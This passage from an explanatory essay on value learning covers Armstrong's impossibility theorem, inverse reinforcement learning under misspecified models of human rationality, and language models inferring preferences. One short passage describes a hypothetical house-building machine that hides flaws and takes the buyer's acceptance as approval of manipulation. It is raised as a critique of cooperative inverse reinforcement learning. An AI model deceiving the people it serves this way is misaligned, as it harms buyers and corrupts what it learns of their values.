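People separate one another's preferences from their mistakes all the time, and they often agree on which is which. *Humans interpreting humans*, another of Armstrong's essays, gives some examples. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you, they are probably angry with you. If somebody is drunk, they are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong argues that people agree because evolution gave them similar mental machinery for judging others, and that they use much of the same machinery to judge themselves. The essay therefore proposes a normative assumption that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is informative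 about that other person.

Programmers often rely on this assumption without noticing. Suppose a social media company wants to show its users less clickbait. Its programmers collect some examples, see how users engage with them and train a neural network to find other posts with similar engagement. They label the clearest cases among the new posts, retrain the network and repeat until the results look right.

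Clickbait is something that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Clicks are behaviour, but whether people would ultimately want to see a post is a question about their preferences. The programmers answer it from their own judgement when they choose the examples, label new posts and fix what look like obvious errors. They could train a network to recognise dogs in the same way, but whether a photo shows a dog doesn't depend on what its viewers want.

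This works well as long as the programmers judge posts the way the users do. If the programmers think celebrity gossip is worthless, they may label it as clickbait and hide it from people who enjoy it. Measuring the network's accuracy on the labelled posts would not reveal the mistake, because the same programmers wrote the labels.

Critics of Armstrong's proposal object that the way people read each other is as hard to identify as their preferences. If a friend says, "She only bought it because she was drunk," the friend may be giving an honest judgement, making an excuse or misjudging her. To find out which, an observer would have to separate the friend's aims from the friend's errors, which is the same problem the observer faced with the buyer. Armstrong accepts much of this in describing the pessimistic scenario, where there is no principled way to work out how people understand each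 other without already understanding people in that way.

The objection shows that shared assumptions do not get around the impossibility theorem, but they may still be useful. An observer who decides to trust people's verdicts doesn't have to explain how people reach them. The same verdicts can also help to interpret many people, whereas learning one person's preferences reveals much less about anyone else's. However, the observer inherits whatever errors people share. If nearly everyone in a society regards some harmless desire as a sickness, a machine that learned from their verdicts would classify it as one too.

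### What people do and what they approve of

People can also supply labels for their own behaviour. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person has the same preferences when they act and when they judge an action, but their biases may differ. For example, people tend to discount the future less steeply when they say what they want than when they act. Martin argues that any difference between the two must come from bias, and that what they have in common may come from preferences.

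This could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but it can't replace them. Suppose a man spends €30 a week on snacks, and says each Sunday that he would approve of spending €10. If his preferences are the same throughout, at least one of these figures is biased. He may really want to spend €10 but lack self-control in the shop. He may want to spend €30 but enjoy sounding disciplined on Sundays. Or both figures could be biased, with his real preference somewhere in between. The €20 gap is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show which figure is biased, or whether both are.

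The comparison also doesn't reveal biases that affect actions and approval equally. Hearing a high number may raise both the price someone pays and the price they consider fair, so anchoring could leave no gap. Martin notes that racial bias does vary between actions and approval. A gap would appear if an employer marked down minority applicants but disapproved of doing so, though not if the employer defended the practice.

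Regret is another possible source of labels. According to Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions*, feelings such as "I shouldn't have done that!" are one of the main reasons people think of themselves as having certain goals, usually the opposite of what they regret. But people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. Someone who turned down a foolish bet may regret doing so if the bet would have won, and a machine that treated every regret as a sign of error would advise them to take such bets.

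### Looking inside the decision

The impossibility theorem concerns what an observer can learn from a policy alone. Two people with the same policy may reach their decisions differently, so an observer who could also see how they decide would have more evidence about their values.

Armstrong's *Anchoring vs Taste* shows how this could separate a bias from a preference. A person watches one of two films and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In one film, somebody spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, somebody bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The person offers £3 if the wheel lands on £100 or the bar contains nuts, and £1 otherwise. Behaviour alone gives no reason to treat the two effects differently.

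Now suppose that the person's mind has two parts. A modeller picks out the relevant facts and passes them to an assessor, which returns a price. The film also affects the assessor directly. After the film about nuts, the modeller passes on the fact that the bar contains nuts. After the film about the wheel, it passes on only that the item is a bar, but the number on the wheel affects the price anyway. Armstrong adds the normative assumption that facts the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the person's values. Then the effect of the wheel is a bias, while the effect of the nuts is likely to be a preference.

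A different creature could behave identically but have a modeller that passes on the number and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, its liking for high numbers would be a preference and its response to nuts a bias. Armstrong accepts that conclusion, but says that the creature isn't human. The example shows that internal structure can distinguish two agents that behave identically, but it depends heavily on the added assumption. That assumption is doubtful for real people, because a buyer may be happier dealing with a polite vendor without ever thinking of politeness as a reason to pay more.

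The poker player Alice, who may want either to win money from Bob or to lose to him, presents a harder case. Asking her may not help. As *Poker example* points out, people have strong motives to mislead others about both their romantic interests and their poker strategy. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* therefore looks at how she might decide. In that essay she combines two estimates of her chance of winning, one based on the cards (h₁) and one based on Bob's manner (h₂):

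P = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂.

The number a is the weight she gives to the cards. If she wants to win, she calls when P is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. If she wants to lose, she does the reverse. Suppose that the cards suggest a 99 percent chance of winning, but Bob's confidence suggests only 20 percent:

| What Alice wants | Weight on the cards | Combined estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 0.9 | 0.91 | Call |
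| To win | 0.1 | 0.28 | Fold |
| To lose | 0.9 | 0.91 | Fold |
| To lose | 0.1 | 0.28 | Call |

The first and last versions of Alice both call. An observer who could read their procedures would see that one version calls when P is high and the other calls when P is low, and could conclude that they want opposite things.

That conclusion depends on what the numbers mean. The observer can see that h₂ falls when Bob looks confident, but the observer chose to label it "chance of winning judged from Bob's manner". Alice may think that Bob acts confidently when he is bluffing. A low h₂ would then mean that she expects to beat him, and if she folded because of it, she would be trying to lose.

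Watching how h₂ changes could help. If Bob acts confidently and then reveals a strong hand, and h₂ is lower the next time he acts that way, h₂ is probably an estimate of Alice's chances. But people can also be bad at learning. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and Alice chooses "New York". If her picture of how Bob connects words gets worse with every round, she might be losing on purpose. The essay argues that she is still trying to win if that picture is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him.

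This is a reasonable way to interpret her, and people interpret each other this way, but it requires access to her thoughts. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could eventually help by showing how people handle particular concepts. Critics doubt that neuroscience can yet identify a person's mental models well enough, and point out that somebody would still have to decide which models count as the person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, for instance, her brain represents his preferences as well as hers.

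### Learning biases from data

Researchers can try to have a machine learn how a person plans, instead of labelling biases one at a time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew.

Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others had one of five biases. Two of the biased kinds gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but only one of them foresaw that it would do so. Of the other three, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated that chance. Shah and colleagues also made a version of each of these six kinds that made random errors in its choices, for twelve kinds in all.

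The observer saw 8,000 policies and modelled the planner as a neural network that took a grid and a reward function and produced a policy. Training could therefore adjust the planner, the rewards or both until the output matched the behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried two versions, both of which assumed that a person plans the same way in similar grids. In the first, the observer knew the rewards behind 7,000 of the policies, learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that people plan fairly well, so it first trained the network to imitate perfect planners and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour.

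To score each method, the researchers planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the attainable true reward this earned:

| What the observer assumed about the planner | Average share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Only that it was the same in similar grids | 2.6% |
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person plans fairly well, with details learned from behaviour | 86.4% |
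| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

The first row illustrates the impossibility theorem with an experiment in which a method predicted behaviour well without correctly separating values from biases. Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls and tested how well each inferred planner and reward function, used together, predicted the person's moves. For perfect planners, the method with the fewest assumptions predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, compared with 60 to 64 percent for the other methods in the table. It also predicted best for all five biases when the person made no random errors. However, its reward function was almost useless without the planner inferred alongside it.

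The known rewards act as labels that show the observer which odd moves are mistakes. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had expected these labels to help much more than they did. They raised the score from about 76 to 99 percent for people who overvalued immediate rewards and also made random errors. In most other cases, they made little difference or gave slightly worse results than assuming that people plan fairly well.

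Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as a planner. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 to 98 percent for people who planned perfectly. The exact planner also scored at least 87 percent for every biased person who made no random errors, even though it didn't model their biases. But it scored below 9 percent for some people who made random errors, and it averaged 72 percent over all twelve kinds of people, well below both learning methods. So their conclusion holds for people who rarely err at random, but the results for the others favour learning.

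The scoring was also lenient. Shah told Filan that success depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square, and a biased person who eventually gets there reveals where it is. Each simulated person had only one systematic bias, which worked the same way in every grid. Real people use different heuristics for different kinds of decision, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments therefore show that labels can help with more cases of the same bias, but they don't test Armstrong's harder question of whether labels for one bias help to identify another.

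By 2020 Shah doubted that this method would matter for aligning advanced AI. He expected a useful assistant to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and only a little by watching them work. Researchers have continued to infer biases from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for instance, models what people pay attention to as well as what they do. Language models have also made the written record a practical source of labels.

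### What language models have learned from text

Language models train on the kind of writing that Armstrong hoped a few labels would make usable. This writing contains many judgements about which lives are enviable, which purchases were foolish and which excuses are convincing. A model could have learned from them what people prefer, and perhaps also when people are mistaken about their own preferences.

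There is good evidence that models learn what people prefer. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would choose for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other respects. The researchers analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people and gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

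The model also came close on how much income people would trade for other things. Its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human ones. It could not have copied the human figures, because the researchers questioned it before publishing the survey.

But this study tests whether a model agrees with people's choices, not whether it can identify which of those choices are mistakes. If most people underestimate how much friendship would matter to them when they compare two life stories, a model that underestimates it equally will score well. Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise that people's words and actions often differ, and that neither is automatically the better guide. They avoid one common source of error by using stories that don't require anyone to judge probabilities, but they still treat the survey answers as evidence of preferences.

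*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) makes a similar assumption. It tests whether a language model can learn a decision maker's preferences from past choices and give suitable advice about new ones. The model succeeds reliably in some regions and persistently fails in others. The decision makers' choices follow a theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected. The study counts advice as good if it respects that aversion. Someone who considered the aversion a bias would want advice that corrected for it, and could call the same recommendations failures.

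Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, test the separation more directly. They work with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns a reward function from their choices. The usual method assumes noisy rationality with the same reliability, β, for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that a bias explains each choice. If that probability is D, they set

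β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10 percent chance of bias gets a β of 0.98 and one with a 90 percent chance gets 0.02, so the second has almost no influence on what the model learns.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. A famous question of this kind is the Linda problem, which describes a woman who was active in left-wing causes as a student and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers simulated people who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more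 often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

One detail supports Armstrong's optimistic scenario. For the larger set of questions, a small language model judged which of two answers was more biased, and for some biases it consistently picked the wrong one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases, then reversed the model's judgements on them. The model could already tell the answers apart, and a few labels were enough to identify the more biased one. But because each bias had its own labels, the experiment doesn't show that labels for anchoring would have corrected the model's judgements about the gambler's fallacy.

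The questions also had correct answers, which makes them more like the social security digits example than the rude vendor example. Where no answer is correct, lowering β could replace people's preferences with the language model's judgments. If the model labelled paying more to a polite vendor as a bias, training would largely ignore the choices of everyone who did so, and the resulting reward function would imply that people care little about manners. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. Of the biases in their material, stereotyping is the closest to Armstrong's example of racial bias, so their results do not test the harder half of his contrast.

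## How the observer's assumptions about rationality change the result

Horter and colleagues changed what a model learned from the same human choices by changing β, the assumed reliability of each choice. Every inference from behaviour to values depends in this way on the planner the observer assumes. Some wrong assumptions do little harm, but others can reverse the conclusion.

### What nine choices in ten reveal

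Under noisy rationality, the chance that a person picks an option x depends on its value to them, V(x):

P(x) ∝ exp(β · V(x)).

Suppose a person picks tea A over tea B nine times in ten. The formula puts the odds of picking A at exp(β · (V(A) − V(B))) to 1, and the observed odds are 9 to 1, so

β · (V(A) − V(B)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The choices determine this product but neither of its factors:

| β | How much better A is | The person, on this account |
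|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.1 points | Slightly prefers A and is very sensitive to small differences |
| 2.2 | 1 point | Prefers A and makes some errors |
| 0.22 | 10 points | Strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly |
| −2.2 | −1 point | Prefers B but tends to pick what is worse |

The claim that A is better than B holds for every positive β. If β is also the same for all of the person's choices, the observer can compare the strengths of their preferences. If the person picks C over D 99 times in 100, the product of β and the gap between C and D is ln 99, or about 4.6. That gap is then about 2.1 times the gap between A and B, whatever β is. An assistant with time to fetch only A or C should fetch C.

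The observer can't compare the strength of two people's preferences without knowing how reliably each of them chooses. Suppose a friend picks B over A six times in ten, so the product of the friend's β and strength of preference is about 0.4. If both people have the same β, the first person's preference for A is over five times as strong as the friend's preference for B, and an assistant buying one tea for both should get A. If the friend's β is ten times smaller, the friend's preference is almost twice as strong as the first person's, and the assistant should get B.

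Even if the observer knows β, the formula doesn't explain why the person sometimes picks B. Researchers in machine learning usually treat those choices as errors. Rawat and Rust describe the usual interpretation in economics, on which the person always picks what is best at the time but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice, such as a mood for B. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, but whether an assistant should serve A every day depends on which one is right. Suppose A is better by 1 point on average. If the choices of B are errors, the person gains 0.1 points a day from always being served A instead of choosing. If they reflect moods that vary as economists usually assume, the person loses about 0.05 points a day.

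### Mistakes that repeat

Random errors make a preference look weaker than it would in someone who never erred, but systematic errors can make a person appear to have a preference they don't have. Suppose that β is 1 and that B is really 0.8 points better than A, but the café lists A first, which affects the person's choices as much as adding 3 points to A's value. The net pull towards A is 2.2 points, so the person picks A nine times in ten. An observer who assumes that all errors are random will conclude that A is 2.2 points better, and will become more certain of this with each choice they observe.

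The more reliably someone chooses the wrong option by mistake, the more strongly they seem to prefer it. If the person picked A on all 1,000 visits, the observer could be 95 percent confident that A was at least 5.8 points better.

The observer can't count on detecting the error from the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person takes each available action at least some of the time, noisy rationality fits their behaviour under some reward function. If the person doesn't choose that way, the reward function may not be theirs. To discover the mistake in the café, the observer would need to see the person choose from a menu that lists B first, and to assume that the person doesn't care about the menu's order.

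### A machine that misreads circular preferences

A machine that acts on a wrong assumption can also miss the evidence that would correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* in 2016. It is a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine assumes the person's moves are part of the best possible strategy. It can still learn the right values if the person makes random errors or is slightly biased, but critics have constructed cases in which other kinds of irrationality mislead it.

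In one case, a person has circular preferences. When offered two options at a time, they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, they pick C half the time, B a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. The machine assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Both give A 0 points. One gives B 10 and C 5, and the other gives B 5 and C 10. Offering all three options subtracts 1 point.

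The machine expects the person to pick the best option, so it expects 10 points from offering B and C, and 9 from offering all three. It offers B and C, the person picks B, and the machine concludes that B is worth 10 and C is worth 5. If it had offered all three, the person would most likely have picked C. If it had offered A and B, the person would have picked A, which is worthless under both reward functions, and that would have shown that something was wrong. But the machine has no reason to make either offer while it assumes the person picks the best option.

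This can happen even if the machine can predict all of the person's choices, because it doesn't use its predictions to interpret those choices. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks options only where the person's choices are consistent, would leave all three options unranked.

The problem can arise even with ordinary preferences. Suppose a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The machine assumes that they could solve it if they wanted to, so when they give up, it concludes that they don't want to. If giving a hint has any downside, the machine never gives one.

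In a more worrying case, a machine builds houses and can hide their flaws. It doesn't know whether the buyer minds this kind of manipulation, but it expects a buyer who minds to reject the house. A real buyer doesn't notice the flaws and accepts the house, which the machine takes as evidence that the buyer approves of being manipulated.

These cases are objections to assuming ideal play. A machine could play the same game with a more realistic model of the person, but it would need some information about the person's errors, which raises the question of how much.

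### Experiments with eight biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this question with simulated people. With real people, they would have had no independent record of anyone's reward function to check the inferences against. They began with the standard equation for a perfect planner, which says that the value of a situation is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows:

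V(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

They then altered one part of the equation at a time to produce eight departures from rationality:

| Part of the equation | Simulated people |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Make random errors (noisy rationality) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudge how predictable the results of their actions are (illusion of control) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Are too optimistic or too pessimistic |
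| Size of rewards | Weigh losses and gains differently, and respond less and less to larger amounts |
| Adding rewards together | Care about the best moment instead of the total |
| Weight on the future | Discount the future too steeply |
| Weight on the future | Look only a few steps ahead |
| Weight on the future | Discount the near future steeply and the distant future less so |

The simulated people acted in 20 small, randomly generated environments, on a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes, and in a driving task that involved merging into traffic. The random environments had 64 possible reward functions. The observer updated its beliefs about them after watching up to 30 steps, and Chan and colleagues scored it by the probability it gave to the true reward function.

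An observer that assumed noisy rationality when the person had a different bias could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Suppose a person on the ice walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The observer wrongly concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to the person.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which assuming noisy rationality did only moderately worse than learning people's biases. The results differ partly because Shah and colleagues used lenient scoring, whereas Chan and colleagues' measure heavily penalises an observer who becomes confident in the wrong reward function. Chan and colleagues also compared noisy rationality with an exact model of the bias, not with a neural network that had to learn it.

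The observer didn't need an exact model to infer a person's values better than by assuming noisy rationality. In many cases it was enough to know the type of bias, even if the observer was wrong about its strength. An observer could also confuse two forms of short-sightedness, assuming that a person discounted the future steeply when they only looked a few steps ahead, and still do better than by assuming noisy rationality. This supports the idea that a rough assumption about someone's rationality can be useful, as long as it gets the general type of bias right.

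### Why irrational people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of both. In the driving task, for example, the four possible reward functions differed in things like how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

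| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 7 | 25% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 3 | 50% |

These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported scores. The observer started at 25 percent, so it learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. Behaviour is informative only if people with different values behave differently, but good planning can lead them to the same plan.

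Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about which reward function is true, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it exactly. For example, if A is better than B by 1, 2 or 3 points, a perfect chooser always picks A, but a noisy chooser with a β of 1 picks it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time. An observer who knows β can work out the size of the gap from these percentages.

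In the random environments, seven of the eight departures from rationality, each set to its most informative strength, made people's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. Many biases made inference harder when very strong. One of the best results came from people who treated every possible outcome of an action as almost equally likely, which is the reverse of an illusion of control. The experiments therefore show that biases can help an observer, but not that people's actual biases do.

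### Which errors in the model are harmless

Later work has examined *misspecification*, a mismatch between the observer's model of a person and how the person actually chooses, in more general terms. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who assumes a planner f when the person really uses a planner g. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R̂ that would produce it under the assumed planner:

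f(R̂) = g(R*).

An error in the model is harmless if R̂ always agrees with R* about whatever the observer needs to know. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who needs to know either which policies are best or how all policies rank from best to worst.

| The observer assumes | The person actually | What the observer is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Is noisily rational with a different positive β | The ranking of all policies |
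| Noisy rationality | Takes the best action in each situation most often, and every other action sometimes | The best policies |
| Noisy rationality | Discounts the future at a different rate, or has different beliefs about the effects of actions | Neither |
| Perfect rationality | Departs from it in any way | Neither |

As in the tea example, a wrong β is harmless here because it changes only the units of the inferred rewards.

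The second row requires much less of the person. Suppose someone goes to the best of three restaurants 40 percent of the time, the worst 35 percent and the middling one 25 percent. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will wrongly rank the worst restaurant above the middling one but will still identify the best. The person's errors can follow any pattern as long as the best option remains their most common choice, which it did not in the café that listed A first.

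### Small errors about time and belief

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an observer whose discount rate is nearly right is not guaranteed to infer values that are nearly right. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the values would be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer has the discount rate even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5, so the two may be almost unrelated.

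The proof relies on reward shaping, as in the earlier example of a lottery buyer whose pleasure at the purchase cancels their disappointment at the draw a week later. Suppose an excitable buyer gets 890 points of pleasure and 1,000 of disappointment, while a calm buyer feels neither. If both count a point next week as worth 0.89 points today, they behave identically, because the excitable buyer's later disappointment counts as 890 points today and cancels the pleasure.

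An observer who thinks the excitable buyer and the calm buyer both discount at 0.90 must draw the same conclusions about both. But at that rate the disappointment weighs 900 points, so buying is worth 10 points less to the excitable buyer than to the calm one. This difference could determine whether they should buy at all. Judging their values at 0.89 would remove it, but would create differences between reward functions that the observer can't tell apart at 0.90.

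The same thing can happen if the observer is slightly wrong about what a person believes. Suppose the ferry passenger from the earlier example, who expects calm and rough seas equally often, gains 1,000 points from a calm crossing and loses 1,000 from a rough one. They behave like someone who doesn't care about the sea. But an observer who thinks the passenger expects calm seas 51 percent of the time would calculate that, with these feelings, the passenger values an average crossing at 20 points.

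These examples depend on very large feelings that almost exactly cancel. In the lottery example, the error equals the size of the disappointment multiplied by the difference between the discount rates. If the disappointment were 10 points instead of 1,000, the error would be 0.1 points. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the limits must not exclude the true one. Ruling out enormous hidden feelings seems reasonable for lottery tickets, but less so for exercise or study. There, people often weigh a lot of effort now against a large benefit later, and a small error about how they discount the future could reverse the conclusion about what they want.

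Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the person's values, tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred values. Under noisy rationality, a person who picks A over B 50.1 percent of the time prefers A, but an observer who estimates 49.9 percent would infer that they prefer B. This result is less troubling than it sounds because their measure of distance ignores how strong preferences are. It counts this example as a complete reversal, even though someone so close to indifference would lose very little from getting B.

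### Whether better models lead to better inferences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they start with a negative result of their own. They consider people choosing from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model, but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. This person favours exactly the actions in the record, such as turning the wheel 12.037 degrees but not 12.036. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

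They then prove that large errors of this kind are impossible under two conditions. The data must single out one set of values under the correct model, and the person's choices must respond to their values in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more should never make them switch to vanilla. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe the person's true values and θ̂ for the observer's estimate, then on average

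‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures how far the observer's model is from the person's actual behaviour in the situations they encounter, and c measures how strongly the regularity condition holds. A more accurate model lowers the limit on the squared error, and halving D halves that limit.

The guarantee can still be weak. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D when the observer has the wrong discount rate. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount rates of 0.89 and 0.90, the limit is about 3.6. That is about twice the difference, on the same measure, between someone who picks A nine times in ten and someone who picks B nine times in ten, which is about 1.8.

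Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than this calculation. In three small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. Small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred values. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the observer's model more like these people's behaviour, its estimate of where the people were trying to land steadily improved.

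Hong and colleagues could check the observer's answer because the game determined where people should land. Chan and colleagues could not have done this with people's own values, because nobody assigns those. But the observer in the game had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, which is easier than inferring people's ordinary values.

Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the regularity condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides allow different sets of reward functions. An observer who already knows the general form of a person's values, and has to estimate only a few numbers, can expect a better model to help, but it may not help an observer who allows every possible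 reward function.

### How rational language models expect people to be

Language models can also interpret people's choices, and their assumptions about rationality affect what they infer. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict the choices people had made between two gambles in 9,831 problems.

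When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting which gambles people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without written reasoning, its predictions were further from the rule but no closer to people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to human behaviour.

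Liu and colleagues also asked language models to infer people's preferences from their choices. They used 47 decisions from an earlier psychology experiment, in which somebody chose between sets of sweets or sets of electric shocks. Choosing one sweet over two others suggests a strong liking for it, but accepting one shock to avoid two others is weak evidence of how the person feels about that shock. GPT-4o's judgements of how strongly each decision revealed a preference correlated at 0.97 with people's judgements and at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes rational choice.

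So people also interpret one another as more rational than they are. A machine that relied on the way people judge each other, as Armstrong proposes, would inherit this error along with others that people share.

Research on newer models gives only indirect evidence about whether they still make this assumption, because it examines how the models themselves choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the risky choices of leading reasoning models are close to those of a perfectly rational agent. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), longer reasoning gave models a nearly perfect memory for evidence and made their choices follow their beliefs more closely. Models that other researchers had trained on human choices still didn't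 use people's strategy.

But newer models aren't simply rational. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product when the prompt encouraged them to think about enjoyment rather than practicality. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because people pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26 percent of the analysed combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. Neither larger model size nor written reasoning reliably made the models' behaviour more humanlike.

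A model that predicted people's choices from what it would choose itself could therefore be wrong in several ways. GPT-4o did nearly this when Liu and colleagues told it to act as a participant, and its choices were about as rational as its predictions. Newer models may distinguish their own choices from other people's. In the study by Abdel Haq and colleagues, GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices between life stories well, but those stories didn't require anyone to judge probabilities, which the models Liu and colleagues tested got wrong.

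## How people's self-knowledge and inner conflicts change what they reveal

An observer has to make assumptions about a person's rationality, but people also make assumptions about their own. Two people with the same values and the same weakness for a temptation may behave differently because only one of them expects to give in and so can plan to avoid it.

### Two routes to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine two people walking through a small town to find lunch. The direct road to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop, and a longer road avoids it. Another, identical branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to where they start. One person sets off for the café by the direct road but goes into the donut shop on the way. The other takes the longer road and eats at the café.

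Evans and colleagues explain both routes by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. As the delay grows, the reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If k is 1 per day, a person would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A *sophisticated* agent foresees such reversals and a *naive* one doesn't, though both discount in the same way.

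To see what each route reveals, suppose a donut is worth 10 points, the café is worth V, and k is 1 per minute. The nearer donut shop is 9 minutes away and the one on the direct road is 10. The café is 12 minutes away by the direct road and 14 by the longer one.

At the start, the nearer donut counts for 10/10 = 1 point and the café for V/13, so a naive person sets off for the café if V is above 13. At the door of the shop on the way, a donut counts for its full 10 points and the café, still 2 minutes away, for V/3, so they go into the shop if V is below 30. A sophisticated person knows that if V is below 30, the direct road would end in a donut, which they could get sooner at the nearer branch. The café by the longer road counts for V/15, so they take that road if V is between 15 and 30. If V is above 30, they can safely take the direct road past the shop.

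| Route | Value of the café if the person is naive | Value if the person is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road, stopping for a donut | 13 to 30 | No value fits |
| Longer road to the café | No value fits | 15 to 30 |
| Straight to the nearer donut shop | Below 13 | Below 15 |
| Direct road to the café | Above 30 | Above 30 |

An observer who sees either of the two roundabout routes, and knows only that the person is either naive or sophisticated, can conclude that the person values the café more than a donut, even if the person ended up eating the donut. The observer learns less when the person goes straight to the nearer donut shop, even though that looks like the clearest sign of a taste for donuts, because the café could be worth either 12 points or 5.

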